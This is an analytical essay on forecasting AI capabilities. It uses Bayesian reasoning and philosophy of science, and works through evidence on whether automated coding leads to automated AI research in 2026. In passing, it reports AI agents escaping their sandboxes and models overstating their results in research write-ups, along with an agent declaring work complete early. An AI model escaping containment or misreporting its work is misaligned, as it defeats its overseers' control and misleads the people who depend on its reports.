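*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* applies the NP-complete analogy to a smaller class of tasks. It agrees that the first-step fallacy is real, but objects that Mitchell left out what solving chess led to. It argues that once researchers had solved chess, they could easily adapt the techniques to other problems that a program can solve by searching a tree of moves, and that this is how DeepMind got from AlphaGo to its successors so quickly.

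Deep Blue's method for playing chess did not carry over to Go, where a player has about 250 possible moves each turn, compared with about 35 in chess. It took another 19 years for a computer to beat one of the best Go players. DeepMind's method for Go did carry over to other games. The company developed it through AlphaZero into MuZero, which mastered Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and dozens of Atari video games without being given the rules. How far success at one game extended to others therefore depended on the method, and neither method extended to conversation.

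### Five explanations for a missing second capability

When A has arrived and B has not, the link between them may be false, but the cause may instead be timing, the tests, or something outside the model.

| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The link is false | See whether other systems with A also lack B, and whether training on A improves B at all |
| The lag has not run out | Compare the date with the lag in the written forecast, and see whether scores on an easier version of B are rising |
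| A system passed the test for A without having A | Give it new problems in a different format, and look for shortcuts in the old ones |
| The model has B, but testers have not elicited it | Try better tools, more computation, repeated attempts and some practice on B |
| Something outside the model prevents B | Ask whether a skilled person would face the same obstacle, and test B in a trial where the obstacle is absent |

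The explanations can overlap. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving is an obstacle outside the cars' software, but the state imposed it because of what the cars had done, so it is also evidence against their ability. Clinical trials are a clearer example of an outside obstacle, because a drug designed by a brilliant human chemist would spend just as many years in them.

People tend to stop checking when they find the explanation they wanted. A forecaster attached to the link will look for a missing tool or a regulatory barrier, and a sceptic will not. Checking all five explanations guards against both biases. For chess, four of the five fail fairly quickly. Deep Blue really could play, nobody could have got a conversation out of a program that contained only chess, no regulator stood in the way, and Hofstadter had allowed no lag.

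### Gold medals and clock faces

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* gives a more recent example of the first capability arriving without the second. Google's Gemini Deep Think won olympiad gold in July 2025. In March 2026, the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, was right 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

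A model's success at olympiad proofs and failure at reading clocks matters to anyone who predicts AI capabilities from human ones, since nearly every human medallist can tell the time. On that reasoning, a delay can't explain the failure, because children learn to read clocks long before they learn to write proofs. Examiners marked the olympiad proofs, so the medal was not a fluke of the test, and no outside obstacle stops a model from looking at a picture of a clock.

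Elicitation accounts for part of the gap. An older leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page shows one Qwen model at 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in the version that reasons at length. GPT-5 scored 32.8% in its chat version and 11.1% at high reasoning effort. Testers who tried only the reasoning versions would have badly underestimated both families. Still, the best result in March was about 40 points below people's. Fine-tuning didn't remove the problem either. Stanford HAI describes a study in which models fine-tuned on 5,000 synthetic clock images improved on familiar styles of clock, but not on photographs of real clocks or on dials with distorted shapes or thinner hands. When a model confused the hour and minute hands, its judgement of their direction got worse too.

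Winning medals did not imply that the models of 2025 could read clocks, but this did not mean AI would be slow to learn. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that the best model scored 13.3% when ClockBench came out in September 2025. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.7% a year later, although the benchmark had grown in between. Illingworth's explanation is that a clock face has a right answer and anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like. Clock reading is easy to check and practise, which is a better reason than medals to expect AI to learn it.

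The contrast also misled people in the other direction. Someone who argued in March 2026 that a machine unable to read a clock was years away from serious mathematics would have been proved wrong that September, when OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result. At that time, the best model was still misreading a third of the clocks.

### Why a failed forecast leaves a choice

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own, because deriving a prediction from it requires other assumptions, such as that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions must be wrong, but the failure does not settle which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient from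 symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart.

A claim that one capability implies another yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, conditions that a forecast relies on without stating them. Gajewski expects that dexterous robots will soon build other robots, but this assumes that the parts will be available, that a company will pay for the attempts and that the planning software will work with the robot's motors. If no robot has assembled a copy of itself by the deadline, he can blame any of these assumptions rather than the claim itself.

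When a forecast fails, logic alone doesn't show which of its assumptions was wrong. Some philosophers have drawn radical conclusions from this. The introduction to a translation of Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* summarises Larry Laudan's reply that such claims are either true but harmless or dramatic and false. Some choices of which assumption to reject are more reasonable than others, since forecasters can often check an assumption separately. For example, they can connect the robot to different planning software and see whether it does better.

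The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos argued that when a defender blames an auxiliary assumption, the repair must predict something new that could turn out to be false. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and blamed the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. He calculated where another planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune very close to that spot. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever confirmed a sighting of Vulcan, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the oddity. Both repairs met Lakatos's standard when Le Verrier proposed them, because each predicted a new planet in a place astronomers could check.

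Suppose a robot passes the dexterity test, but 24 months later no robot has built another. One defender of the forecast says that the wires keep snapping, and that with stronger cables the same robot and software will build another robot in at least three of ten attempts by next June. Anyone can check that prediction. Another defender says that the robot can't have been truly dexterous. This claim would also be testable if the defender named a harder dexterity test and predicted that robots passing it would build other robots. Without such a test, the defender could explain away any failure in the same way.

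### How belief should fall while the lag runs

Forecasters can change their minds before the deadline. Suppose a claim gives B an 80% chance of arriving within 24 months of A, a rival view gives it 20%, and a forecaster finds the two equally believable on the day A arrives.

The simplest assumption is that B has the same chance of arriving each month until it arrives. That chance is about 6.5% a month under the claim, which gives B an 80% probability of arriving within 24 months, and about 0.9% under the rival, which gives it 20%. The probability that B is still missing after *t* months is then 0.2^(t/24) under the claim and 0.8^(t/24) under the rival. Dividing the first by the second gives a Bayes factor of 0.25^(t/24), so each month without B multiplies the odds on the claim by about 0.94.

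| Months since A | B still missing, on the claim | B still missing, on the rival view | Belief in the claim | Chance of B before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 67% | 95% | 41% | 38% |
| 12 | 45% | 89% | 33% | 25% |
| 18 | 30% | 85% | 26% | 13% |
| 24 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

If half of the lag passes without B, belief in the claim falls from a half to a third. The earlier B arrives, the more strongly it supports the claim. Its arrival at six months would raise belief to about 84%, compared with about 64% if it arrived just before the deadline.

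The monthly chance of B arriving need not be constant. Even if the link is sound, B might take at least a year to build, so under the claim it would have no chance of arriving in the first 12 months. If B has the same small chance every month under the rival view, a year without B would raise belief in the claim slightly, to 53%. All the evidence against the claim would come in the second year, and belief would end at 20% as before. A forecaster who intends to say "it was always going to take a while" should therefore include the delay in the original forecast.

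The same calculation can include auxiliary assumptions, such as the absence of a government ban. Suppose both sides gave a 15% chance to a ban that would make B impossible. Of the claim's 20% chance of failure, 15 points then come from the ban and 5 from everything else, while the rival's 80% splits into 15 and 65. If the government imposes the ban on the day A arrives, the next two years provide no evidence about the link, and belief in the claim should stay at 50%. If there is no ban and B still doesn't arrive, belief should fall to 5 ÷ 70, or about 7%. The 20% in the table is right only for someone who doesn't know whether there was a ban. It is therefore worth finding out whether an excuse is true, because a true one can restore most of the lost belief and a false one lowers belief much further.

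### What should change and what need not

When a forecast fails, confidence should also fall in other forecasts that rest on the same reason. Suppose someone expected a Go champion to be generally intelligent for the reason Hofstadter gave about chess, that nobody can play so deep a game without general intelligence. They give the Go forecast an 80% chance if the reason is sound and 20% if it isn't. If they think the reason is as likely to be sound as not, the Go forecast starts at 50%. Once the failed chess forecast has lowered their belief in the reason to 20%, their confidence in the Go forecast should fall to 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%, or 32%, before anyone has built a Go program. Forecasts that rest on other reasons need not change. Deep Blue was no evidence against AlphaZero's method carrying over from Go to chess, because that forecast depended on a similarity between the two games.

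A also loses its value as a warning sign. A ministry might have planned to start work on rules for self-building robots when a robot passed the dexterity test. If a robot passed but self-building robots did not follow, the ministry would need a different trigger. Keeping the old one would cause more false alarms or, worse, lead officials to ignore alarms.

The probability that B arrives by another route need not change much. In the example, the rival view gave B a 20% chance in 24 months for reasons unrelated to A. Those reasons are just as good after the deadline, so the forecast for the next 24 months should still be near 20%.

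When a forecast fails, people often wrongly assume that the capability is far off. Mitchell's paper opens with several failed forecasts about driverless cars, including Elon Musk's 2019 promise of more than a million Teslas with full self-driving within a year. None had come true when she wrote in 2021. By 2025, according to Stanford HAI, Waymo was giving about 450,000 driverless rides a week in five American cities. The companies had been wrong about the dates and their reasons for choosing them, but anyone who concluded that driverless taxis were decades away made a larger mistake.

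### When the second capability comes first

Sometimes a system has B but lacks A, which counts most heavily against a claim that A is needed for B. Hans Moravec made such a claim about people, in a passage that Mitchell quotes. He believed that deliberate reasoning is a thin veneer, effective only because a much older and mostly unconscious knowledge of perceiving and moving supports it. If the same were true of machines, a model that misreads half the clocks it is shown should not be able to solve olympiad problems by reasoning.

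A defender could say that language models get this older knowledge from human writing about the physical world. By Lakatos's standard, this repair is promising because it makes a new prediction, that a model trained only on mathematics, with no descriptions of everyday life, should reason much worse than one trained on ordinary text with the same amount of computation. AlphaZero is a weak counterexample, because choosing moves in a game may not require the kind of reasoning Moravec meant.

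Before dropping the claim that B requires A, testers should check that the system really lacks A by trying as hard to elicit it as they would to elicit B.

If B arrives without A, the claim that A is enough for B can still be true, because it allows for other ways to reach B. But A becomes a less informative sign of B. In the robot example, the forecaster gave the self-copying robot a 60% chance with dexterity and 15% without it. If robots start to assemble copies of themselves by some clumsy method that fails the dexterity test, 15% was probably too low. Raising it narrows the gap between the two figures, and dexterity is a useful sign only because of that gap. Anyone who had been waiting for A before preparing for B should start at once.

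### Moving the bar, and finding out that it was in the wrong place

After a machine passes a test, people often decide that the test never showed intelligence. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called this an odd paradox of the field, and it is now known as the AI effect. People regarded chess, speech recognition and reading printed text as AI problems until computers could do them, and then as ordinary software.

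In September, a week after OpenAI announced the Navier-Stokes result, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years earlier, even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and machines solved Millennium Prize Problems. Now that both had happened, he complained, people were insisting that nobody had ever doubted it and naming some further feat that would really change their minds. He called this a shell game. His test is to imagine sending the news back twenty years and ask what you would have concluded from it then.

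Imagining how people would have reacted to today's news years ago is a good way to catch those who have quietly changed their standard, but it doesn't show that the old standard was any good. If someone had sent the news of Deep Blue's victory back to 1979, Hofstadter would have concluded that machines had achieved general intelligence. He would have been mistaken, and people who decided after 1997 that chess had been a poor test were right. Aaronson's case is stronger than Hofstadter's would have been because it rests on several different signs, including agents that escape their sandboxes and dozens of open problems solved by general models. One poor proxy could fool everyone, but a whole set of them is less likely to fail in the same direction.

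To tell an honest discovery about a test from a moved bar, ask these questions:

- Did the critic raise the objection before the result? Christiano wrote three years before the olympiad medal that gold was a noisy measure, and gave his reasons.
- Does the objection name a failure that others can reproduce? Anyone with access to Deep Blue could have confirmed that it was unable to say what checkmate is.
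- Would the critic have dismissed a failure on the same test? Someone who cited low scores as evidence against AI can't call the test meaningless once the scores are high.
- Has the critic named a replacement test, and said how much passing it would change their mind?

Davis's review gave a specific list of questions that Deep Blue could not answer, and he published it before the program beat Kasparov. But he also maintained that the earlier match had proved Hofstadter profoundly right, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and finding the program's weaknesses. He said the essential point would remain even if a later program overcame this ability. Davis therefore treated Kasparov's victory as support for Hofstadter but would not have treated a defeat as evidence against Hofstadter.

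Today's sceptics will soon face the same questions about clock reading. If a model reaches 90% on ClockBench in 2027, some of the people who cited the 2026 scores as proof that AI cannot see properly will say that developers just trained it on clocks. They may be right, since training on clocks is easy and the gains from the earlier fine-tuning did not carry over to unfamiliar dials. They could make that claim testable now by setting aside a few hundred photographs of real clocks with thin hands and distorted faces and stating what score on them would change their minds.

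## Worked case: automated coding and automated AI research

Hofstadter's forecast was easy to judge because Deep Blue plainly had no general intelligence. The forecast that AI will do AI research once it can write software well is harder to judge because part of it has already come true.

People expect automated coding to lead to automated AI research because AI researchers work largely in code. Someone with an idea for a better training method has to write the program, run it on many chips, work out why it crashed and analyse the results. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay from Hyperdimensional, assumes that a great deal of AI research and engineering is "essentially reducible to the engineering of software". Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build even better AI.

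Researchers in the field held a similar view before AI could code well. In interviews for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), most expected that AI able to solve the existing engineering tests would significantly speed up AI research and development (R&D), though they thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. By May 2026, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, thought AI could do the engineering. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and Clark concluded in *Automating AI Research* that AI could now automate "a major component of AI R&D". He later conceded in his newsletter, Import AI, that there was little evidence of AI having the rare insights that change a whole field.

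Nobody agreed beforehand on what would count as AI doing research, and much of the present disagreement comes from that.

### The benchmarks-and-gaps model

The most detailed forecast of this kind accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI system that a company could run, using 5% of its computing power, as 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

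One of their two methods, benchmarks-and-gaps, is a chain of linking claims with a lag for each:

1. Forecast when AI will saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems.
2. List what a system that saturates RE-Bench would still lack, and turn each gap into a milestone. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so AI has to pass them in order.
3. Estimate how many months each gap would take to cross at the 2024 pace of AI progress, with a range.
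4. Add the months together.
5. Shorten the total because AI will speed up its own development along the way, and allow for other delays and for companies having better models than they release.

A computer repeats the calculation many times with different values from the ranges, which gives a spread of possible dates.

For the first step, Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human expert on each task would get. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours. The best AI system at the time scored about 0.6, and an S-shaped curve fitted to past records reached 1.5 during 2026. Lifland's own range was much wider, from September 2025 to January 2031.

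The table gives their median estimates for each gap, in months, and those of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
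| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a guide. A gap can exceed its median by much more than it can fall below it, so the median of the total is somewhat higher than the sum of the medians.

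One long gap can move the date by years. Suppose AI saturates RE-Bench in July 2026 and progress continues at the 2024 pace. Lifland's 42.5 months would then put the superhuman coder in January 2030. That total includes a median of 6 months for learning to work without tests, which Lifland gave a range of 0.8 to 45 months. At the low end, the superhuman coder would arrive five months earlier, in August 2029. At the high end, it would arrive in April 2033. Even if AI doubled the pace of progress throughout, the high end could still move the date from April 2028 to November 2029.

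Working without tests, the gap between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are not, is also where the forecasters differed most. Jurkovic's and FutureSearch's forecasts were more than 15 months apart.

The full simulation gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. The ranges began in 2025 or 2026 and ended in 2044 for one forecast and after 2050 for the other two. Lifland revised the model a month later and got a median of 2030. In December 2025, the forecasters disclosed a mistake in their code. In one example, they had meant AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the program used 3.06. The mistake had made the median about nine months too early.

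The model also stops at the superhuman coder, which can implement experiments but by definition need not be able to think of them or choose between them. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least the "research taste", or judgement, of a typical researcher at a leading company. The link from coding to research depends heavily on that guess.

### How the forecasters revised their dates

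In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average across categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power.

METR's time horizon for coding tasks at 80% reliability had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027. It had grown only 0.66 times as fast as a curve on a graph the forecasters had published, which contained an error. The speed-up of AI research, however, was well behind the forecast. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate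 for the start. They judged that AI was helping a lot with coding and much less with the rest of AI research.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when a leading company will have an "Automated Coder", meaning that it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that the time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, which by itself brings the date forward by about six months if the time horizon doubles every four months.

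By mid-2026 the forecasters estimated the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. They had also become less willing to rely on time horizons, because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation. This problem affects the first step in stating any linking claim, and they found it only after making the forecast.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made "roughly two years of historical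 progress over the last year".

METR was confident that computing power had not caused the change, because Anthropic's use of it in training had not grown faster than before. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. That would mean AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If about half of earlier progress came from better algorithms, as Jurkovic assumed for 2024, algorithmic progress would have had to become about 2.4 times as fast. In the *AI 2027* scenario, it is 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.

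The acceleration surprised some people who followed the field closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The true figure may be lower. METR pointed out that the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),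 writing that publishing the details would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster.

A new training method could also explain some acceleration without any help from AI. Epoch AI found that three of four public measures of progress had sped up, apparently because reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI's figures show a smaller change than Anthropic's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. However, the two figures come from different versions of the index.

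### Evidence from the code and the tasks

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. It also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, and humans supervised the work Claude led.

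The amount of code written is a poor measure of research output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate one from the other when Anthropic's daily code output was still only eight times its earlier level. Using standard economic models, he concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, so it is too high if AI writes longer programs to do the same job. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

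Staff estimates don't help much. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and because people are bad at estimating their own speed-up. If everyone worked 12 times as fast but progress was only 1.9 times as fast, most of the extra work would have been wasted or waiting for something else.

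The figures for what AI does at Anthropic are also hard to reconcile. In June, according to The Decoder, the company said humans still made a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Two months later, it said Claude was leading about a quarter of the work. Both could be true only if "directing" and "leading" mean quite different things.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more useful measure, the estimated share of research tasks that agents finish without help. From March to October 2026 it rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which would account for some of the rise. The rates varied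 a great deal by type of task:

| Task | Agents finish it unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The two lowest rates are for building software. If AI had mastered coding and lacked only the rest of research, we would expect those rates to be the highest. The tasks probably differ in difficulty, since watching a training run may only require noticing that a number has stopped falling. But a model that scores over 90% on SWE-bench can evidently still fail at much of the engineering in an AI company.

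OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its newest models came from. Researchers working on pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from text) credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

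### Evidence that AI cannot yet do the research itself

In most tests of AI research, an agent tries to improve a score that a machine can calculate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted to test research that can't be scored this way. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for computing, and internet access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

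The agents did all the engineering without help. They set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had more trouble testing ideas than coming up with them. They proposed directions very similar to those of the human authors, and one of the agents' papers got 3 out of 4 for originality. But they tested their hypotheses on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course fundamentally after that. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* adds that one agent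 declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000.

Two papers are a very small sample. If agents could produce an acceptable paper four times in ten, they would still fail twice in a row 36% of the time. If they could do it once in ten, they would fail twice 81% of the time, so two rejections are only 2.25 times as probable under the more pessimistic view. The low marks and the consistent pattern of mistakes are stronger evidence than the rejections, but the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

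Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to find a training method as good as a recent human-devised one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

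Agents that choose their own questions do no better. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that five times picked a question and carried it through to a revised paper. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a conference workshop but not for the main conference, and rated their novelty low. Nobody compared those ratings with human decisions, so they show little more than what AI reviewers thought of the papers.

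### How both can be true

The two sets of results measure different second capabilities:

| Second capability | Evidence | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making human researchers faster | Progress at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast | Arrived, but the size is uncertain |
| Finishing tasks that researchers set | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI | Arrived for about half of short tasks |
| Inventing a training method | 15% and 2% of a human method's gain | Not yet |
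| Answering an open question well enough to publish | Two papers, both rejected | Not yet, on a small test |
| Choosing which questions are worth asking | Low novelty ratings | Not yet |

An agent can speed up research a lot while failing at most of its tasks. Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours. The researcher lets an agent try it first, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent got it wrong. When agents succeeded 13% of the time, the task would have taken an average of 0.5 + 0.87 × 6 hours, or about 5.7, saving 17 minutes. At 35%, it takes 4.4 hours, saving 1.6 hours. The saving therefore grows more than fivefold when the success rate rises less than threefold.

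Those savings depend on checking being quick. If it took two hours instead of half an hour, the average at 35% would be 5.9 hours and the agent would save almost no time. OpenAI's researchers told the company that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

The definition of the first capability also matters. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). At about that time, people still had to step in on more than half of the tasks that would take four to eight hours (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says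 Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*). A system that sometimes completes tasks of several days is a much weaker achievement than one that usually does.

### Which explanation fits

Which of the five explanations for a missing second capability fits best depends on the version of the claim.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the coding that their projects needed but could not do the research. They lacked another component of research, the judgement to see when evidence is too weak or an approach has failed. So coding skill was not enough for these agents to do research, but the claim that it speeds up research has held up well.

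*AI 2027* also forecasts a lag between the first superhuman coder and AI taking over research. No company has a superhuman coder yet, so the failures of 2026 don't count against that part of the forecast. Scores on easier versions of research are rising quickly. OpenAI's figures imply that the odds of success rose nearly threefold in seven months for the shorter tasks and more than threefold for the longer ones. If the odds kept multiplying at those rates, both success rates would reach 90% in early 2028, close to OpenAI's own target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. But that extrapolation rests on only two data points for each kind of task, and finishing set tasks of a few hours is not the same as doing research.

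Benchmarks have made automated coding look more complete than it is. SWE-bench problems come with a way to check the answer, unlike much of the engineering at OpenAI. The forecasters at FutureSearch, who in 2025 allowed 18 months for AI to learn to work without tests, seem to have understood this better than Jurkovic, who allowed three months.

Better elicitation would probably help somewhat. Kirgis and colleagues saw almost all the same failures when they repeated one of their two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which makes it less likely that their setup caused them. But both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are now behind the best models, and an agent that stops with half its budget unspent might do better if the software made it continue. The team plans to test newer models with improved software.

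An outside obstacle, such as a shortage of computing power, explains the least. Human researchers also wait for computing power, and OpenAI expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, but the agents that failed had resources to spare. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

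It is unclear whether the training that produced coding ability will also produce research judgement. Published papers, like published proofs, leave out the dead ends, and choices of research direction take a long time to check. But a machine can check some kinds of judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. A company that runs thousands of experiments has plenty of examples for that kind of training. One pretraining researcher at OpenAI told the company that they were better than the agents at seeing which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would remain true for long.

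### Measurements that would settle it

Chan and colleagues propose 14 things to measure. They warn that benchmarks can show that AI is getting closer to automating research but perhaps not how far away it is. Real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and gives messier feedback. Several of their other measurements would distinguish AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them:

| Measurement | If AI mainly helps | If AI is taking over |
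|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing people, AI, and people working with AI on the same research tasks | People with AI do best | AI alone does as well |
| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | Less coding, more choosing and checking | Little hands-on research of any kind |
| Number of researchers | Steady or growing | Falling while progress continues |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Rising slowly | Rising steeply |
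| AI's part in big decisions, such as which large model to train | Suggests and analyses | Decides, with little review |
| What AI may do without approval | Small, reversible actions | Large experiments and training runs |

The trials would be the most informative because they measure AI's contribution directly instead of asking people to estimate it. But they take up skilled researchers' time, and their results depend on the tasks and people chosen. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence. They also want companies to record how often AI-written work turns out to have defects, which would show whether low-effort checks are missing mistakes.

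The number of researchers is easy to count, but it can be a misleading measure of automation because a company that finds each researcher more productive may hire more of them. OpenAI's staff said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months, yet the company has been adding people to its safety teams.

Someone also has to define the whole job of AI R&D. Epoch AI has divided it into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. OpenAI used this framework to classify what its agents do, and found in August that they were doing more of every kind of work, but very little high-level planning. Ratings like these would be more useful if weighted by how much time people spend on each task, because automating fifty minor tasks may matter less than automating one task that holds up the rest.

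A dated forecast could use the tests that Kirgis and colleagues designed. Suppose that in March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher, someone gives the best available agents the questions from ten unpublished papers, and the original authors grade the results without knowing which papers an AI wrote. A believer in the link expects each AI-written paper to have a 40% chance of acceptance, and a sceptic 10%. If the authors accept none, that result is about 58 times as probable on the sceptic's view. Two acceptances would slightly favour the sceptic. Three would be nearly four times as probable on the believer's view, and five about 135 times. The two should also agree now on how much the agents may spend and what counts as human help, since either could change the result.
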